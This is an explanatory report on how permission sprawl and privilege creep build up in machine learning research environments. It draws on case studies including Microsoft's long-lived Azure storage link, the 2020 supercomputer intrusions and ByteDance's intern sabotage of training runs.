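# Permission sprawl and privilege creep in machine learning research environments

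## How access builds up in a growing research lab

Access control is the part of computer security that determines who may read, change or run what. An *identity* is anything that can receive access, whether a person, a program, a training job or an AI agent. The basic unit of access control is the *entitlement*, one right that one identity holds, such as a researcher's right to read a particular storage bucket. Identities tend to gain entitlements faster than anyone removes them. *Privilege creep* is the build-up of entitlements on one identity beyond what its work requires, as when a researcher who left the speech team a year ago can still overwrite the speech datasets. *Permission sprawl* is the same excess across a whole organisation, including forgotten accounts, roles and tokens, such as an intern's login that still works after the internship has ended or a key in a script that nobody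 runs.

This excess violates the principle of *least privilege*, which holds that an identity should have only the access its current task needs. Saltzer and Schroeder wrote in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) that every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Under this principle, a job that trains on one dataset could read that dataset, write its own checkpoints and do nothing else. An error, a malicious program or an intruder posing as a legitimate user could then do only what the task itself required. The principle is difficult to maintain because access usually remains after a task ends.

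### What there is to have access to

A lab trains its models on a compute cluster, a large pool of machines that many people share. *High-Performance Computing Security Architecture, Threat Analysis, and Security Posture* (Guo, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2024), a guide from the US standards agency NIST, describes the usual layout. A user connects to a login node and submits a job to a scheduler, a program such as Slurm or Kubernetes, which allocates compute nodes and starts the job there. Researchers need to log in and submit jobs, but only administrators need access to the management servers, where the scheduler runs.

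The jobs read from and write to shared storage, which holds the training datasets and the checkpoints. Checkpoints are copies of a model's weights, saved at intervals so that a run can resume after a crash. The weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and together with the code that runs them, they make up the model. Data engineers need to write datasets, training jobs need to read them and write checkpoints, and evaluation teams need to read the checkpoints. Guo and colleagues warn that on many such systems, only file permissions and the operating system's checks separate one user from another.

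Three more systems surround the cluster. Code repositories hold the software, which researchers and engineers change and automated pipelines fetch, test and install. Infrastructure engineers use the cloud console to create machines, storage and new identities, so an administrator there can often grant any other access. A secrets store holds the passwords, keys and tokens that programs use to authenticate to one another, and each program should be able to fetch only its own. OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) describes a real environment with most of these parts, built on Microsoft's Azure cloud. OpenAI restricts who can create or trigger its infrastructure pipelines because the pipeline service can access secrets.

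Much of the traffic between these systems involves no person. A *service account* is an identity used by software, such as the account a nightly evaluation job uses to read new checkpoints. Such a job often authenticates with a *long-lived credential*, which is a key, token or password that works for months or years, or until someone revokes it. One example is an access key that an engineer pasted into the settings during the job's first week.

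Under these arrangements, an identity can reach more than its listed entitlements show. Its *effective access* is everything it can reach, including through the other accounts, jobs and services it controls. For example, if an engineer has no right to read checkpoints but can edit the nightly job that reads them, the engineer's effective access includes the checkpoints.

### Where the excess comes from

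A new researcher cannot work without access, and on the first day nobody knows exactly what the work will require. The quick solution is to assign a broad role, a named set of entitlements that covers whatever anyone on the team might use. Schneier (2009), in *Is Perfect Access Control Possible?*, compared this to giving someone an entire file cabinet because picking out the right files is harder. Discussing research by Eric Johnson at Dartmouth's Tuck School of Business, he reported that organisations generally do not know who has which role, and that neither employees nor their bosses know. According to EdScoop's *Universities still granting admin privileges to all employees, survey finds*, about 30% of respondents in 2017 said that their institution automatically gave every employee administrator privileges, and a 2022 survey of 59 university IT support staff found no change. That sample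 is small and covers one professional group, but many machine learning researchers trained at universities.

A manager short of time can also ask for a newcomer to get the same access as an existing colleague. If the colleague has been there four years, the newcomer starts with permissions left over from those four years, even though nobody has decided that either person needs them all.

The simplest cause of privilege creep is that nobody cancels an employee's old access rights when they change roles, as *I'm Sorry Dave* (2025) notes in applying personnel security methods to AI systems. Johnson recorded 1,000 role changes in three months in one business group of 3,000 people, a rate that would average more than one change per person per year if it continued. In a research lab, the number of formal role changes probably understates how often access needs change. Someone who moves from a training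 run to an evaluation to a paper deadline needs different access each time but keeps the same job title, so no personnel record shows when they stopped using the old access.

Access also grows when a job fails with a "permission denied" error and an administrator has to get it running. *How do system administrators resolve access-denied issues in the real world?* (2017) traced many of the resulting security mistakes to administrators trying one change after another until the error went away. Shen, Shan and Zhou, in *Improving Logging to Reduce Permission Over-Granting Mistakes*, cite a study of forum and mailing-list posts in which 38.1% of access-denied problems ended with a fix that granted too much access. People who post on forums may have harder cases than most, so the share in ordinary work could be lower.

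Carelessness is only part of the reason access builds up. Missing or incomplete log messages can also lead administrators to make insecure fixes. Shen and colleagues examined five widely used server programs and found that, at the default settings, between 14.1% and 64.7% of the places where the code denies access produced no log message. They then gave six real cases to 32 administrators, who made 27 insecure fixes with the original messages but only one with messages that supplied the missing details.

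Access also builds up in software. The easiest way to give a training job access to its data is to run it under the account of the person who submitted it, and Guo and colleagues note that schedulers act on behalf of users. A script that needs one dataset then has every permission its owner has accumulated since joining the lab, as does any outside code it loads.

A separate service account avoids that, but someone has to list its permissions, and a hurried developer lists more than it needs. In *Permissions on the Loose*, Yeboah-Duako and Datta (2026) measured this excess in 789 open-source applications built for Amazon's Lambda service, which runs small functions on demand. They used the source code to identify which cloud operations each function calls, then compared these with the permissions the developers had declared. The average application had 418.75 permissions and needed 1.55.

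Wildcards cause most of the excess permissions. One short entry can grant all 106 actions on Amazon's S3 storage service, and a bare asterisk grants every action on every service. The average therefore hides a split between the 47.7% of applications that had excess permissions and the rest, which had none. The overprivilege ratio was also much higher where all of an application's functions shared one policy (95.94) than where each function had its own (3.60). These were public GitHub projects, not training infrastructure, so the exact figures will not carry over to a lab, but the habit of using wildcards to get software deployed quickly very likely will.

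Entitlements can grow even when nobody in the organisation decides to expand them. Cloud providers maintain ready-made policies, and Yeboah-Duako and Datta recount that in December 2021 Amazon mistakenly added the right to read stored objects to a policy meant to cover only metadata.

AI agents are the newest source of accumulated access. An agent that works with an employee's credentials starts with all the access the employee has collected, then gains more through its own approvals. Many agent programs ask the user before a risky action and store the answer for next time. *When Consent Outlives Context* (2026) ran agents through ordinary command-line tasks, then measured the share of actions that would have needed approval at the outset but now ran without a prompt. For the agent Goose, the share was 100% after one task. For Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, it was 12% after one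 task, 44% after two and 84% after 64.

### Why removal lags

Access builds up because labs remove permissions more slowly than they grant them, mainly because missing permissions are easier to notice than excess ones. When a missing permission stops work, someone with a deadline complains to someone who can fix it. Nobody complains about an excess permission because it doesn't interrupt any work, and the holder may not even know about it. Shen and colleagues point out that an over-grant can go unnoticed for months, until a malicious user exploits it.

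*Standing access* is access that is always on, whether or not anyone is using it. An engineer's administrator rights, for example, still work while the engineer is on holiday. In *The Data Enclave Advantage*, Bistolfi, Georgescu and Hodson (2025) call standing access the root cause of privilege creep, because granting a permission is easier than revoking one. The paper is a company white paper that promotes an alternative to standing access, and it attributes rather a lot of famous breaches to this one cause, but independent research also finds that permissions are easier to grant than to revoke.

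Removing access is also risky for whoever does it. An administrator might find a service account that nobody claims, with permission to write to a checkpoint bucket. The account may be unused, or a six-week training run may be saving its progress through it, in which case revoking it could lose days of computing time. Leaving it alone has no immediate consequences for the administrator. Sinclair and Smith's *Preventative Directions For Insider Threat Mitigation Via Access Control* collected accounts from practitioners in finance, health care and other industries. One contact in financial services complained that the need to grant access quickly had led to shared passwords and "spaghetti" access controls. Nobody there knew who could reach what, or why, so nobody could be sure that a removal was safe.

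There is a reasonable case for granting too much access rather than too little. Several medical institutions told Sinclair and Smith that they let every clinician see every patient's data, because working out who needs which records is too complex and wrongly refusing access can be fatal. The rules at an oil refinery required a password for the control room, but the password was on the door so that somebody could get in and turn things off in a fire. Researchers face a milder version of this pressure. Guo and colleagues observe that users of shared supercomputers may value security only as long as it does not slow the machine or impede their work. NIST (2026) has since adapted 60 of its general security controls to such machines, taking performance into account.

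A lab that refuses too many access requests can expect its researchers to share passwords or move data somewhere more convenient. That leaves the lab worse off, because it can find and revoke excess access in its own records but has no record of a shared password.

### How fast the gap opens

A small model gives a feeling for the speed. Its numbers are invented and describe no actual lab. Suppose that a person gains *g* entitlements a month and that each one already held has a probability *r* of removal in any given month. The expected holding next month is then (1 − *r*) times this month's, plus *g*. Starting from nothing, the holding after *t* months is

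(*g*/*r*)(1 − (1 − *r*)^*t*)

If a person gains two entitlements a month (*g* = 2) and the lab removes 2% of those held each month (*r* = 0.02), the person holds about 52 after 36 months. If the need for each entitlement has a 0.2 probability of lapsing each month, an entitlement stays useful for five months on average. Replacing *r* with 0.2 gives the number still needed, about 10, so roughly four in five of the entitlements are surplus.

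| Months since joining | Entitlements held | Entitlements needed |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 11 | 7 |
| 12 | 22 | 9 |
| 24 | 38 | 10 |
| 36 | 52 | 10 |
| 60 | 70 | 10 |

In the first six months the two columns are close, and a manager who checked then would see little wrong. Need levels off after about a year, while the holding keeps climbing towards *g*/*r*, which is 100. If *g* falls to 1, the person holds 26 entitlements after three years and needs 5, so the surplus is smaller but makes up the same proportion of the holding. A higher removal rate reduces that proportion. With *r* at 0.1 and *g* back at 2, the holding after three years is about 20. In a lab of 500 people like the one in the table, the surplus at 36 months would be about 21,000 entitlements, excluding service accounts.

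The model is crude because real removals come in bursts, when people leave or auditors arrive, and because the formula leaves out needed rights that an administrator removes by mistake and soon has to restore. It is still useful for sorting remedies by the quantity they change. An *access review* is a periodic check in which a manager or system owner confirms or removes each entitlement, such as a quarterly list on which a team lead marks who still needs the evaluation data. It raises *r* if the reviewer removes entitlements. *Just-in-time access* is granted on request and expires automatically after a limited time, such as four hours of administrator rights to repair a storage server, so nobody has to remember to remove it. *Multi-party approval* requires more than one authorised person to consent to a grant or action. For example, two managers might have to approve before anyone can read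 the checkpoints of an unreleased model. This requirement lowers *g* for the rights it covers.

### Why model weights raise the stakes

The model treats all entitlements as equal, but a few matter far more than the rest. If someone misuses a leftover right to delete a dataset, the lab can restore the data from a backup, if it has one. If someone misuses a leftover right to start jobs, the lab loses some computing time. A leftover right to read model weights is more dangerous because a single copy of the files contains the product of the whole training effort. Anyone with that copy and suitable hardware can run the trained model without the lab's permission or knowledge. The lab can revoke the credential afterwards, but it cannot get the files back or be sure that the thief has not passed them on.

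OpenAI put unreleased model weights first among the things its research infrastructure has to protect, and several of the stricter security schemes for AI labs begin by limiting who can access them. A lab cannot simply lock its weights away, because training jobs write them, evaluation jobs read them, and researchers load them to try new ideas. Many identities have therefore needed access at some point. If nobody has revoked that access, someone who steals one of their credentials can still open the files, even if the access has gone unused for two years.

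## A storage link that stayed valid for years: Microsoft's AI researchers, 2020 to 2023

In 2020, researchers in Microsoft's AI division published a set of image-recognition models on the code-hosting site GitHub. The GitHub page gave readers a link to download the model files from Azure Storage, Microsoft's cloud storage service. Three years later, the cloud security company Wiz found that the link gave access to the entire storage account, the unit in which Azure groups a customer's files. According to Wiz's *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers*, the link also granted full control, so anyone who had it could delete and overwrite files as well as read them.

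Besides the models, the account held 38 terabytes of private data, including disk backups of two employees' workstations. The backups contained passwords to Microsoft services, secret keys and more than 30,000 internal Teams messages from 359 employees. The storage account still appeared private in Azure's settings.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 July 2020 | The researchers post the first link, which expires on 5 October 2021 |
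| 6 October 2021 | A new expiry date of 6 October 2051 replaces the old one |
| 22 June 2023 | Wiz finds the link and reports it to Microsoft |
| 24 June 2023 | Microsoft revokes the link |
| 7 July 2023 | A new link appears on GitHub |
| 18 September 2023 | Wiz and Microsoft publish their accounts |

The first link had a sensible lifetime of about 15 months, but in October 2021, the day after it expired, somebody extended it by thirty years. Neither company has explained why, but an expired link breaks a public download, and an expiry date in 2051 avoids the need for another renewal.

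A link to a whole account also covers anything added to the account later. If an employee had saved a workstation backup there in 2022, the link would have exposed it immediately, even though nobody had changed the link or granted new permissions.

### How serious it was

Wiz called the exposure "a major data leak", and its researcher Shir Tamari told TechTarget that practically anyone could have discovered and exploited it. Microsoft (2023) replied that the exposed information concerned only two former employees and their workstations. It said the incident exposed no customer data and put no other internal service at risk, and that Azure Storage itself had no flaw.

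The two reports mostly agree on the data. Microsoft counted the two people whose backups were in the storage account, while Wiz counted everyone whose messages were in those backups. The reports are harder to reconcile on the passwords, which Microsoft did not mention. The passwords may no longer have worked, since their owners had left the company.

Microsoft also did not discuss the right to overwrite files. Wiz pointed out that the models were in a file format that can carry executable code, so anyone with the link could have tampered with models that outside researchers downloaded and trusted. Wiz reported no sign that anyone had done this.

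Neither company said whether anyone else had used the link, and it may be impossible to know. Azure keeps its default usage figures for up to 93 days and records more detailed logs only if someone has switched them on for that account. Without those logs, Microsoft could have checked only about three of the 35 months.

Wiz sells tools that detect such links, so it benefits if people see the case as serious, while Microsoft benefits if they see it as minor. Based on the known facts, the harm was modest, but that depended on what the account happened to contain. If the account had been full of unreleased model weights, the same link would have let anyone who had it download them, possibly without leaving a record.

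### How a signed link works

The link contained a *shared access signature*, or SAS, which is Azure's method of putting a permission into a web address. Each storage account has two secret account keys, and either one opens everything in the account. To create an account-level link, someone who holds a key writes a short text that states the scope, the permitted operations and the expiry date. The text can also limit the internet addresses from which requests may come. Microsoft's *Create an account SAS* then defines the signature as

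signature = Base64(HMAC-SHA256(*K*, *s*))

where *s* is the text and *K* is the account key. HMAC-SHA256 combines the two into a code that nobody can feasibly produce without the key, and Base64 writes that code in ordinary characters. The finished link consists of the storage address, the fields of *s* and the signature.

When a request arrives, Azure repeats the calculation with its own copy of *K*. If the result matches the signature and the expiry date has not passed, the request succeeds. A recipient who changes 2021 to 2051 in the address gets an error, because the signature no longer matches. Whoever extended the Microsoft link therefore had to sign a new one with the account key.

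This design is convenient because the recipient needs only a browser and no account, and Azure can check any number of links without storing them. But it also means that Azure has no list of the links. Wiz explains that even when someone creates an account-level link in Azure's web console, the browser fetches the key and signs the link on the user's machine, so Azure does not record the link's creation.

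### Why nobody could list it, review it or revoke it alone

Administrators cannot look up which links exist. In *Reporting on SAS Token Generation*, a question on Microsoft's support forum, sjasper (2020) asked for a report of the users who had created links, and a Microsoft employee answered that there was no direct way to get one. Logs can show which links are being used if someone has turned on logging and accepted the extra charge, but an unused link in an old email does not appear in them until somebody opens it.

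Access reviews also miss account-level links, because these links aren't tied to any identity on the reviewer's list. A reviewer of the Microsoft account could have confirmed every researcher's role, seen that the account was marked private and approved all of the access. Removing a departing researcher's entitlements would not have disabled the link, since its signature depends on the account key, not on the person who used the key.

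Reviewers can also easily miss who has the power to create links, because the roles that grant it look like maintenance roles. Microsoft's *Prevent Shared Key authorization for an Azure Storage account* warns that the roles for managing storage accounts give no direct access to the data in them but do include the right to fetch the account keys. Anyone with a key can read everything in the account and sign links for others.

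Azure cannot revoke a single account-level link, so the administrator has to replace *K*. Every other link signed with the old key then fails too. Microsoft's *Manage access with stored access policies* adds that replacing the key breaks every application that uses it. Having two keys helps somewhat, because the administrator can move known programs to the second key before replacing the first. Links that the administrator doesn't know about still stop working without warning. If a lab keeps its public models and its training data in one account, revoking a link on a web page could halt another team's training run.

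Within two days of Wiz's report, Microsoft revoked the link and blocked all outside access to the account. The replacement link appeared 13 days later, so the public download was probably broken in the meantime.

Microsoft could have acted sooner. Its own scanner, which searches all of its public repositories for exposed credentials, had detected the link, but the finding was marked as a false positive. The company says it has fixed the cause. However, such a scanner only finds links in public code, so it would miss one that a researcher had sent to a colleague.

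### What the alternatives cost

Azure offers three better-controlled ways to share a file, which differ mainly in how long access can last and how precisely an administrator can withdraw it.

| Method | Longest lifetime | How to withdraw access |
|---|---|---|
| Account-level link | No limit by default | Replace the account key |
| Link tied to a stored policy | Set in the policy | Delete or change the policy |
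| Link signed with a user's short-lived key | Seven days | Revoke the user's key or remove the user's role |
| Identity-based access | Until someone removes it | Remove that one identity's role |

A stored policy is a record in Azure that holds the permitted operations and the expiry date. The link contains only the policy's name, and Azure looks up the terms at each request. Deleting the policy immediately stops every link that refers to it and leaves everything else working. Because outside users notice no difference, this is the easiest substitute for a researcher who wants one stable download address. The researcher has to put the files in a suitable container, a kind of top-level folder, and set up the policy. Each container allows only five policies, so a team that might need to cut off six partners separately needs a second container. An administrator can list the policies but still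 can't list the links that use them.

A link signed with a user's short-lived key is easier to trace because it contains the signer's identifier. The signer gets the key by logging in through Entra, Microsoft's identity system. Microsoft's *Create a user delegation SAS* explains that the recipient gets only the rights that the link grants and the signer also has, so a researcher who can only read a dataset cannot use a link to let someone else overwrite it.

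The drawback is the seven-day limit. A researcher can send such a link to a collaborator who will download the data this week, but a link printed in a paper would expire before most readers saw it. To keep a public download available, the team would have to run a service that issues new links. Microsoft's *Announcing user delegation SAS tokens preview for Azure Storage blobs* shows that the method existed in September 2019, ten months before the researchers posted their link, but at that time Microsoft offered it only for non-production use.

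With identity-based access, the lab gives a role to a named person or program instead of sharing a link, and the role appears in the records that reviewers use. Microsoft's *Configure access control for storage accounts* ranks this method first and account keys last. It is also the most work for outside sharing, because each recipient needs an identity that the lab's systems accept, and someone has to add it and later remove it. That is reasonable for five collaborators at a university but unworkable for thousands of strangers who want to try a published model.

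In February 2026 Microsoft began testing a compromise. *Restrict usage of user delegation SAS to an Entra ID identity* (ellievail, 2026) describes how the signer can make a link that works only for one named identity, including one in another organisation. The recipient has to look up two identifiers, send them to the signer and log in before using the link. The storage account's owner must also allow sharing across organisations. A forwarded or leaked copy is useless to anyone else, but the seven-day limit remains.

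The researchers could have shared the 2020 models more simply, since files that everyone may have do not need a secret link. Wiz recommends keeping a separate storage account for anything a company shares with outsiders. If the researchers had put only the published models in such an account and allowed only reading, even a link valid until 2051 would have exposed nothing private. They would have had to set up and maintain one more account.

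### What Microsoft has changed

After the incident, Microsoft advised customers to give every SAS link a lifetime of an hour or less. It has since added a way to enforce a maximum lifetime set by the storage account's owner. Microsoft's *Configure an expiration policy for shared access signatures* describes two settings for handling links that exceed the maximum. "Block" refuses the request, while "Log", the default, allows it and records a message if logging has been configured. In November 2024, Microsoft still described the maximum only as a recommended limit.

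Blocking would have stopped the link set to expire in 2051, but it does not apply to links tied to a stored policy. Some owners must also replace both account keys before they can set a limit, which risks the same disruption that makes old links hard to revoke.

Microsoft has also made the safer links more useful. Since April 2026, a researcher can restrict a user-signed link to one folder (despindola, 2026, *Prefix-scoped access for User Delegation SAS is now generally available*). Before that, such a link in ordinary Azure storage could cover either a single file or a whole container.

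Azure still accepts requests signed with account keys by default. An owner who disables the keys also disables every account-level and policy-based SAS link, and several other Azure services depend on those keys. Because Azure's logs do not distinguish one type of SAS link from another, the owner cannot easily tell in advance which users will lose access. A lab with a new storage account can easily disable the keys on the first day, but a lab with six years of scripts would have to migrate them.

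The problem did recur at Microsoft. Trend Micro's *ZDI-23-1527 and ZDI-23-1528*, from another security vendor, describes over-permissive links elsewhere in the company.

### Leaked keys at AI companies since then

Researchers also leave other long-lived credentials in public places, and ordinary keys and tokens are far more common than signed links. For AI companies, the most direct measurement again comes from Wiz. Its *Exposure Report*, covered in SecureWorld's *Two-Thirds of Leading AI Companies Leaking Secrets on GitHub, Report Finds* (November 2025), examined the private companies on the Forbes AI 50 list, except the few with no presence on GitHub, and found verified leaks at 65% of those examined.

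Wiz searched beyond the companies' main repositories, including old versions of code, deleted copies of repositories and the personal accounts of employees and contributors. One company with a leak had no public repositories and only 14 members on GitHub. At another, a token for the model-sharing site Hugging Face gave access to about 1,000 private models, and employees' keys for an experiment-tracking service exposed the training data of many more.

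The 65% figure needs careful interpretation because Wiz sells secret scanning and counted a company as leaking whether it found one minor key or a way into every model. The figure therefore measures how many companies had lost track of at least one credential, and gives little indication of how much an intruder could have taken. The private models are better evidence of the danger, and so is the fact that almost half of Wiz's warnings never reached the company or got no reply.

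In 2026 an outsider did use such a leak. TrustList's *Together AI says a leaked credential exposed stored prompt samples* reports that an AI coding agent pushed a credential to a public repository belonging to Together AI, a company that runs open models for customers. The outsider downloaded samples of stored prompts, then tested the secrets that users had typed into them. The leaked credential had exposed other credentials, much as the Microsoft link exposed workstation backups containing passwords.

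Larger surveys cover AI developers in general and not the companies that train the leading models:

- GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* counted 1,275,105 leaked keys for AI services on public GitHub in 2025, 81% more than a year earlier. Activity on GitHub grew by 43%, which accounts for part of the rise.
- Ayrey (2026), in *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of HuggingFace Training Data for Secrets*, found 221,303 working credentials in 6,003 public datasets.
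- *Your Space is My Zone* (2026), an academic study of applications on model-sharing sites, found 3,418 leaked tokens in 4,846 of them.
- Jungco (2026), in *26,400 Valid Cloud and AI Keys Exposed on Gitee*, reported on working keys in public code on a Chinese counterpart of GitHub.

GitGuardian and Truffle Security, where Ayrey works, sell tools for finding leaked secrets, so they benefit from alarming totals. The academic studies, without that commercial interest, found the same kind of leak, though on a smaller scale.

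How long a leaked key keeps working matters more for revocation than how many keys leak. GitGuardian retested a set of keys that had been valid in 2022. Nearly 70% still worked in January 2025, and just over 64% a year later. Only about 8% of the surviving keys stopped working during that year, or roughly 0.7% a month. That is about a third of the 2% monthly removal rate assumed in the previous section's invented example, even though these keys were public.

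GitGuardian attributes the delay to teams being unable to replace keys without risking an outage. That fits the trouble with Azure's account keys but is probably only part of the reason. *Keys on Doormats* (2026), an academic study of 10 million websites, found 1,748 valid keys that had been exposed for 12 months on average. When the researchers notified the owners, about half of the exposed keys disappeared within two weeks, which suggests that many owners could remove a key quickly once they were told about it.

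## Shared research clusters: the 2020 supercomputer intrusions and ByteDance's sabotaged training runs

A researcher's key to a shared supercomputer can give access to machines at several institutions, because academic users tend to get accounts on as many as they can, whereas a leaked cloud key usually gives access to one company's account. In May 2020, attackers used stolen credentials to move between such machines, and computing centres across Europe shut out all their users. In 2024, an intern at ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, interfered with colleagues' model training. In both cases, how far one person could reach depended on how the clusters handled keys, files and jobs.

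### Keys, files and jobs on a cluster

Researchers enter a cluster through its login nodes, usually with SSH, a program for running commands on a remote machine. SSH can check a password, but regular users often prefer a key pair because typing a password for every file transfer is tedious. The private key stays on the user's laptop, and the user copies the public key into their account on each machine they want to enter. At login, the laptop signs a message with the private key, and the machine checks the signature against the public key.

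An SSH key doesn't expire by default. It works until somebody deletes the public key or closes the account, even if the account's password changes. A passphrase on the private key stops a thief who has copied the file from using it, but users can choose not to set one. Davenport (2026) points out in *An Attack on the Nation's Supercomputers* that administrators hold the public key but can't see whether the private key has a passphrase or even which computer it is on.

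After logging in, users work in a shared file system. In Linux, every file and directory has one owner and one group, with separate permissions for the owner, the group's members and everyone else on the cluster. Users write these permissions as three digits, each the sum of 4 for reading, 2 for writing and 1 for running a file or entering a directory.

| Directory setting | Owner | Group members | Everyone else |
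|---|---|---|---|
| 750 | Full control | Can read | No access |
| 770 | Full control | Full control | No access |
| 755 | Full control | Can read | Can read |
| 777 | Full control | Full control | Full control |

Suppose a researcher keeps checkpoints in a directory set to 750, and a colleague outside the group wants to evaluate one. An administrator could create a group for the two of them, but the researcher would have to request it and wait. The researcher can instead open the directory to everyone with one command. The setting 755 would be enough, but a researcher in a hurry may well type 777, which also lets everyone change the directory's contents. Permission to delete or replace a file normally depends on the directory that holds it, so other users could delete or replace even a read-only checkpoint. After the evaluation, nothing prompts the researcher to restrict the directory again.

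Because a job has all its owner's rights, a faulty script can delete the owner's checkpoints and overwrite files in any directory that the owner's groups can write to. A running job usually keeps the group memberships it started with, so removing someone from a group may not affect a training run they have already started.

Jobs also load code from shared directories. Anyone who can edit that code can make a colleague's job do anything the colleague is allowed to do, so they effectively have the colleague's access as well as their own.

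### The intrusions of May 2020

ARCHER, at the University of Edinburgh, was then the UK's main academic supercomputer. Its staff disabled logins on 11 May 2020 after discovering an intrusion on the login nodes. The security company Duo reported that centres in Dresden and Stuttgart, and the Leibniz Supercomputing Centre in Bavaria, also took their machines offline.

According to Leibniz, the attackers took over user accounts at other institutions where the private SSH keys had empty passphrases, then used a software flaw to obtain administrator rights at Leibniz. The keys worked because their owners were entitled to log in there. Infosecurity Magazine's *Crypto-Miners Take Out Supercomputers Working on #COVID19* quotes the security team of EGI, a federation of research computing centres, describing an attacker "hopping from one victim to another using compromised SSH credentials". EGI (2020)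 had no evidence that the attack had reached the federation's own centres.

Davenport, who led the response at the University of Bath, thought the attack had begun in Germany and probably entered the UK through ARCHER. UK researchers typically start on a university cluster, then move up to regional and national machines, and the heaviest users have accounts at every level. Bath's staff found one account with onward access to Balena, the university's cluster.

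Each of those accounts may have been justified, but no institution could see them all. Bath could have reviewed every entitlement on Balena and still admitted an attacker who had stolen a valid key in Edinburgh. The permission sprawl extended across organisations, so an access review at a single site would miss most of it.

The attackers' purpose is still unclear. Only some sites found cryptocurrency-mining software, and Davenport suspects the mining was camouflage. Leibniz had found no sign that the intruders had read or altered ordinary users' data.

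### The cost of replacing everyone's credentials

The centres could not tell which keys the attackers had copied, so several of them replaced every key.

| Machine or centre | Closed to users | Reopened | What users had to replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARCHER, Edinburgh | 11 May | 21 May | Password and SSH key |
| Balena, Bath | 13 May | 22 May | University password, if they had used Balena during the attack |
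| Leibniz centre, Bavaria | 11 May | No date set by 21 May | Password and SSH key |

The machines in Dresden and Stuttgart were still offline after ARCHER returned. Isambard, a regional machine in the UK, also went offline, although its staff had found no evidence of an intrusion. According to HPC-UK's *HPC RSE Meeting Notes* (2020), part of Isambard was running again by 26 May, with scrambled passwords and compulsory new SSH keys.

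These outages exaggerate how much computing time revocation takes away, because the centres were also investigating and repairing their machines. Davenport's timeline helps separate the two at Bath. On Thursday 14 May the team told affected users to change their passwords, and on Friday afternoon it thanked them for doing so, though the help desk stayed open for extra hours that night and on Saturday. Balena remained closed for another week, mainly because nobody knew how the attackers had gained administrator rights and an attempt to rebuild the system ran into trouble. Replacing passwords probably accounted for one or two of the nine days. Balena had 3,000 processor cores, so users lost at most 3,000 × 24 × 9, or about 650,000, core-hours over the whole outage.

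At Bath, Davenport also limited the password reset to people who had used Balena between 3 and 15 May. Balena had only 400 users in total. Standard practice would have been to make all 25,000 of the university's users change their passwords, just before students began their first online exams. A lab can limit a reset this way only if it knows who has used a machine and when. Davenport later conceded that the team should have been clearer about which users were affected.

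He was more reluctant to disable SSH keys, which he expected to cause users considerable trouble. A person can choose a new password in a few minutes, but scripts set up long ago may also depend on a key. The research software engineers at the HPC-UK meeting discussed programs that submit and monitor jobs automatically, and large data transfers that reuse one SSH connection for hours. Changing the key breaks these until somebody updates them. Requiring a person to approve each connection may stop them altogether, and the meeting notes record a worry that this would "stymie research". The engineers considered running such programs on machines inside the cluster's security perimeter, or replacing keys with SSH certificates, which can be set to expire.

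SecurityWeek reported that ARCHER's staff stopped logins but let running and queued jobs continue, which also reduced the disruption. An AI lab whose credentials were stolen could do the same to save a six-week training run, but only if it trusts the jobs already in the queue, because any that an attacker submitted would keep running too.

When ARCHER reopened, users needed both a password and a passphrase-protected key. Queen Mary University of London made a similar change and gives the 2020 attack as the reason. A stolen key alone is then not enough to log in, but the key still has no expiry date.

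### What ByteDance confirmed, and what it denied

In October 2024, posts on Chinese social media claimed that an intern had sabotaged training on more than 8,000 of ByteDance's GPUs and caused over $10 million in damage. ByteDance confirmed a smaller incident. Quinn reports in *ByteDance Sacks Intern After AI Interference* that the company said it had dismissed a doctoral intern in August for maliciously interfering with model training. The intern had worked in the commercial technology team, not in its AI Lab.

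ByteDance called the larger figures seriously exaggerated (杨, 2026, *字节前实习生田柯宇回应“模型投毒*). According to the company, the intern tampered with code in June and July because he was unhappy with how the team shared out computing resources, and he disrupted one research project but no official project or other business (TechNode, 2024). ByteDance sued him for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million), 20,000 yuan in expenses and a public apology.

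According to ifeng's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026), the court ordered the intern to pay 500,000 yuan for breach of contract and rejected ByteDance's much larger claim and its demand for an apology. ByteDance appealed, and the appeal was still pending in October 2026. The report also mentions the forfeiture of all his internship wages, while the intern described the 500,000 yuan as equal to those wages plus some legal costs. On either account, the sum is a poor measure of the damage to the training runs.

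The intern, Tian Keyu, gave his version in a podcast on 12 October 2026. Former colleagues published a much more serious account the same day. Huxiu's *双面田柯宇* (2026) summarises their allegations and cautions that they come from one side and that Tian had not yet answered them.

| | ByteDance | Former colleagues | Tian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | June and July 2024 | March to 30 July 2024 | About ten days |
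| Work affected | One research project | An image project, LlamaGen, then a video project, Goku | One other intern's jobs |
| What he did | Wrote and altered code to disrupt training | Altered shared files and the software on a training machine | Stopped or stalled programs by hand, about five times |

Even in Tian's version, the team had weak barriers between its members. He said he acted because the other intern had been stopping colleagues' programs. If so, at least two interns could interfere with other people's jobs. Linux normally lets users stop only their own programs, so the team probably had shared accounts, administrator rights for ordinary members, or a job system that let teammates stop each other's work.

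Tian also said that the company withdrew his access soon after catching him, and that he could no longer log in even to its messaging app. ByteDance could act quickly because it had a suspect and only had to remove that person's access. The computing centres had no suspect in 2020, so every user had to get new credentials.

### Why write access matters as much as read access

Security plans for AI labs often focus on who can read model weights, since a thief needs only one copy. Someone with write access can do a different kind of harm by corrupting work that others still trust.

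The colleagues' account of LlamaGen shows how long sabotage can take to discover. The project used fewer than 100 GPUs and kept some training inputs on the team's shared storage. According to Huxiu's summary, its lead researcher spent weeks adjusting settings and checking the storage while the model produced noise. Training recovered only after he cleared his local copies, downloaded the original files from outside the company and locked their permissions. The team spent more than two months looking for faults in Goku, with engineers working in shifts around the clock.

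Backups help only if the team knows when the tampering began. If a lab keeps two weeks of checkpoints and someone altered the training data three weeks ago, every saved checkpoint contains the damage. Ordinary file records are of limited use because they show who owns a file and when it was last changed, but not who changed it. On Goku, the colleagues relied on login records. An engineer had found altered software on one machine, and the records showed that only Tian and the machine's owners had logged in to it.

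Anyone who can modify a shared library may also be able to read any model weights that jobs using the library can access. Restricting the checkpoint directory therefore does little to protect the checkpoints if every researcher can modify the shared software.

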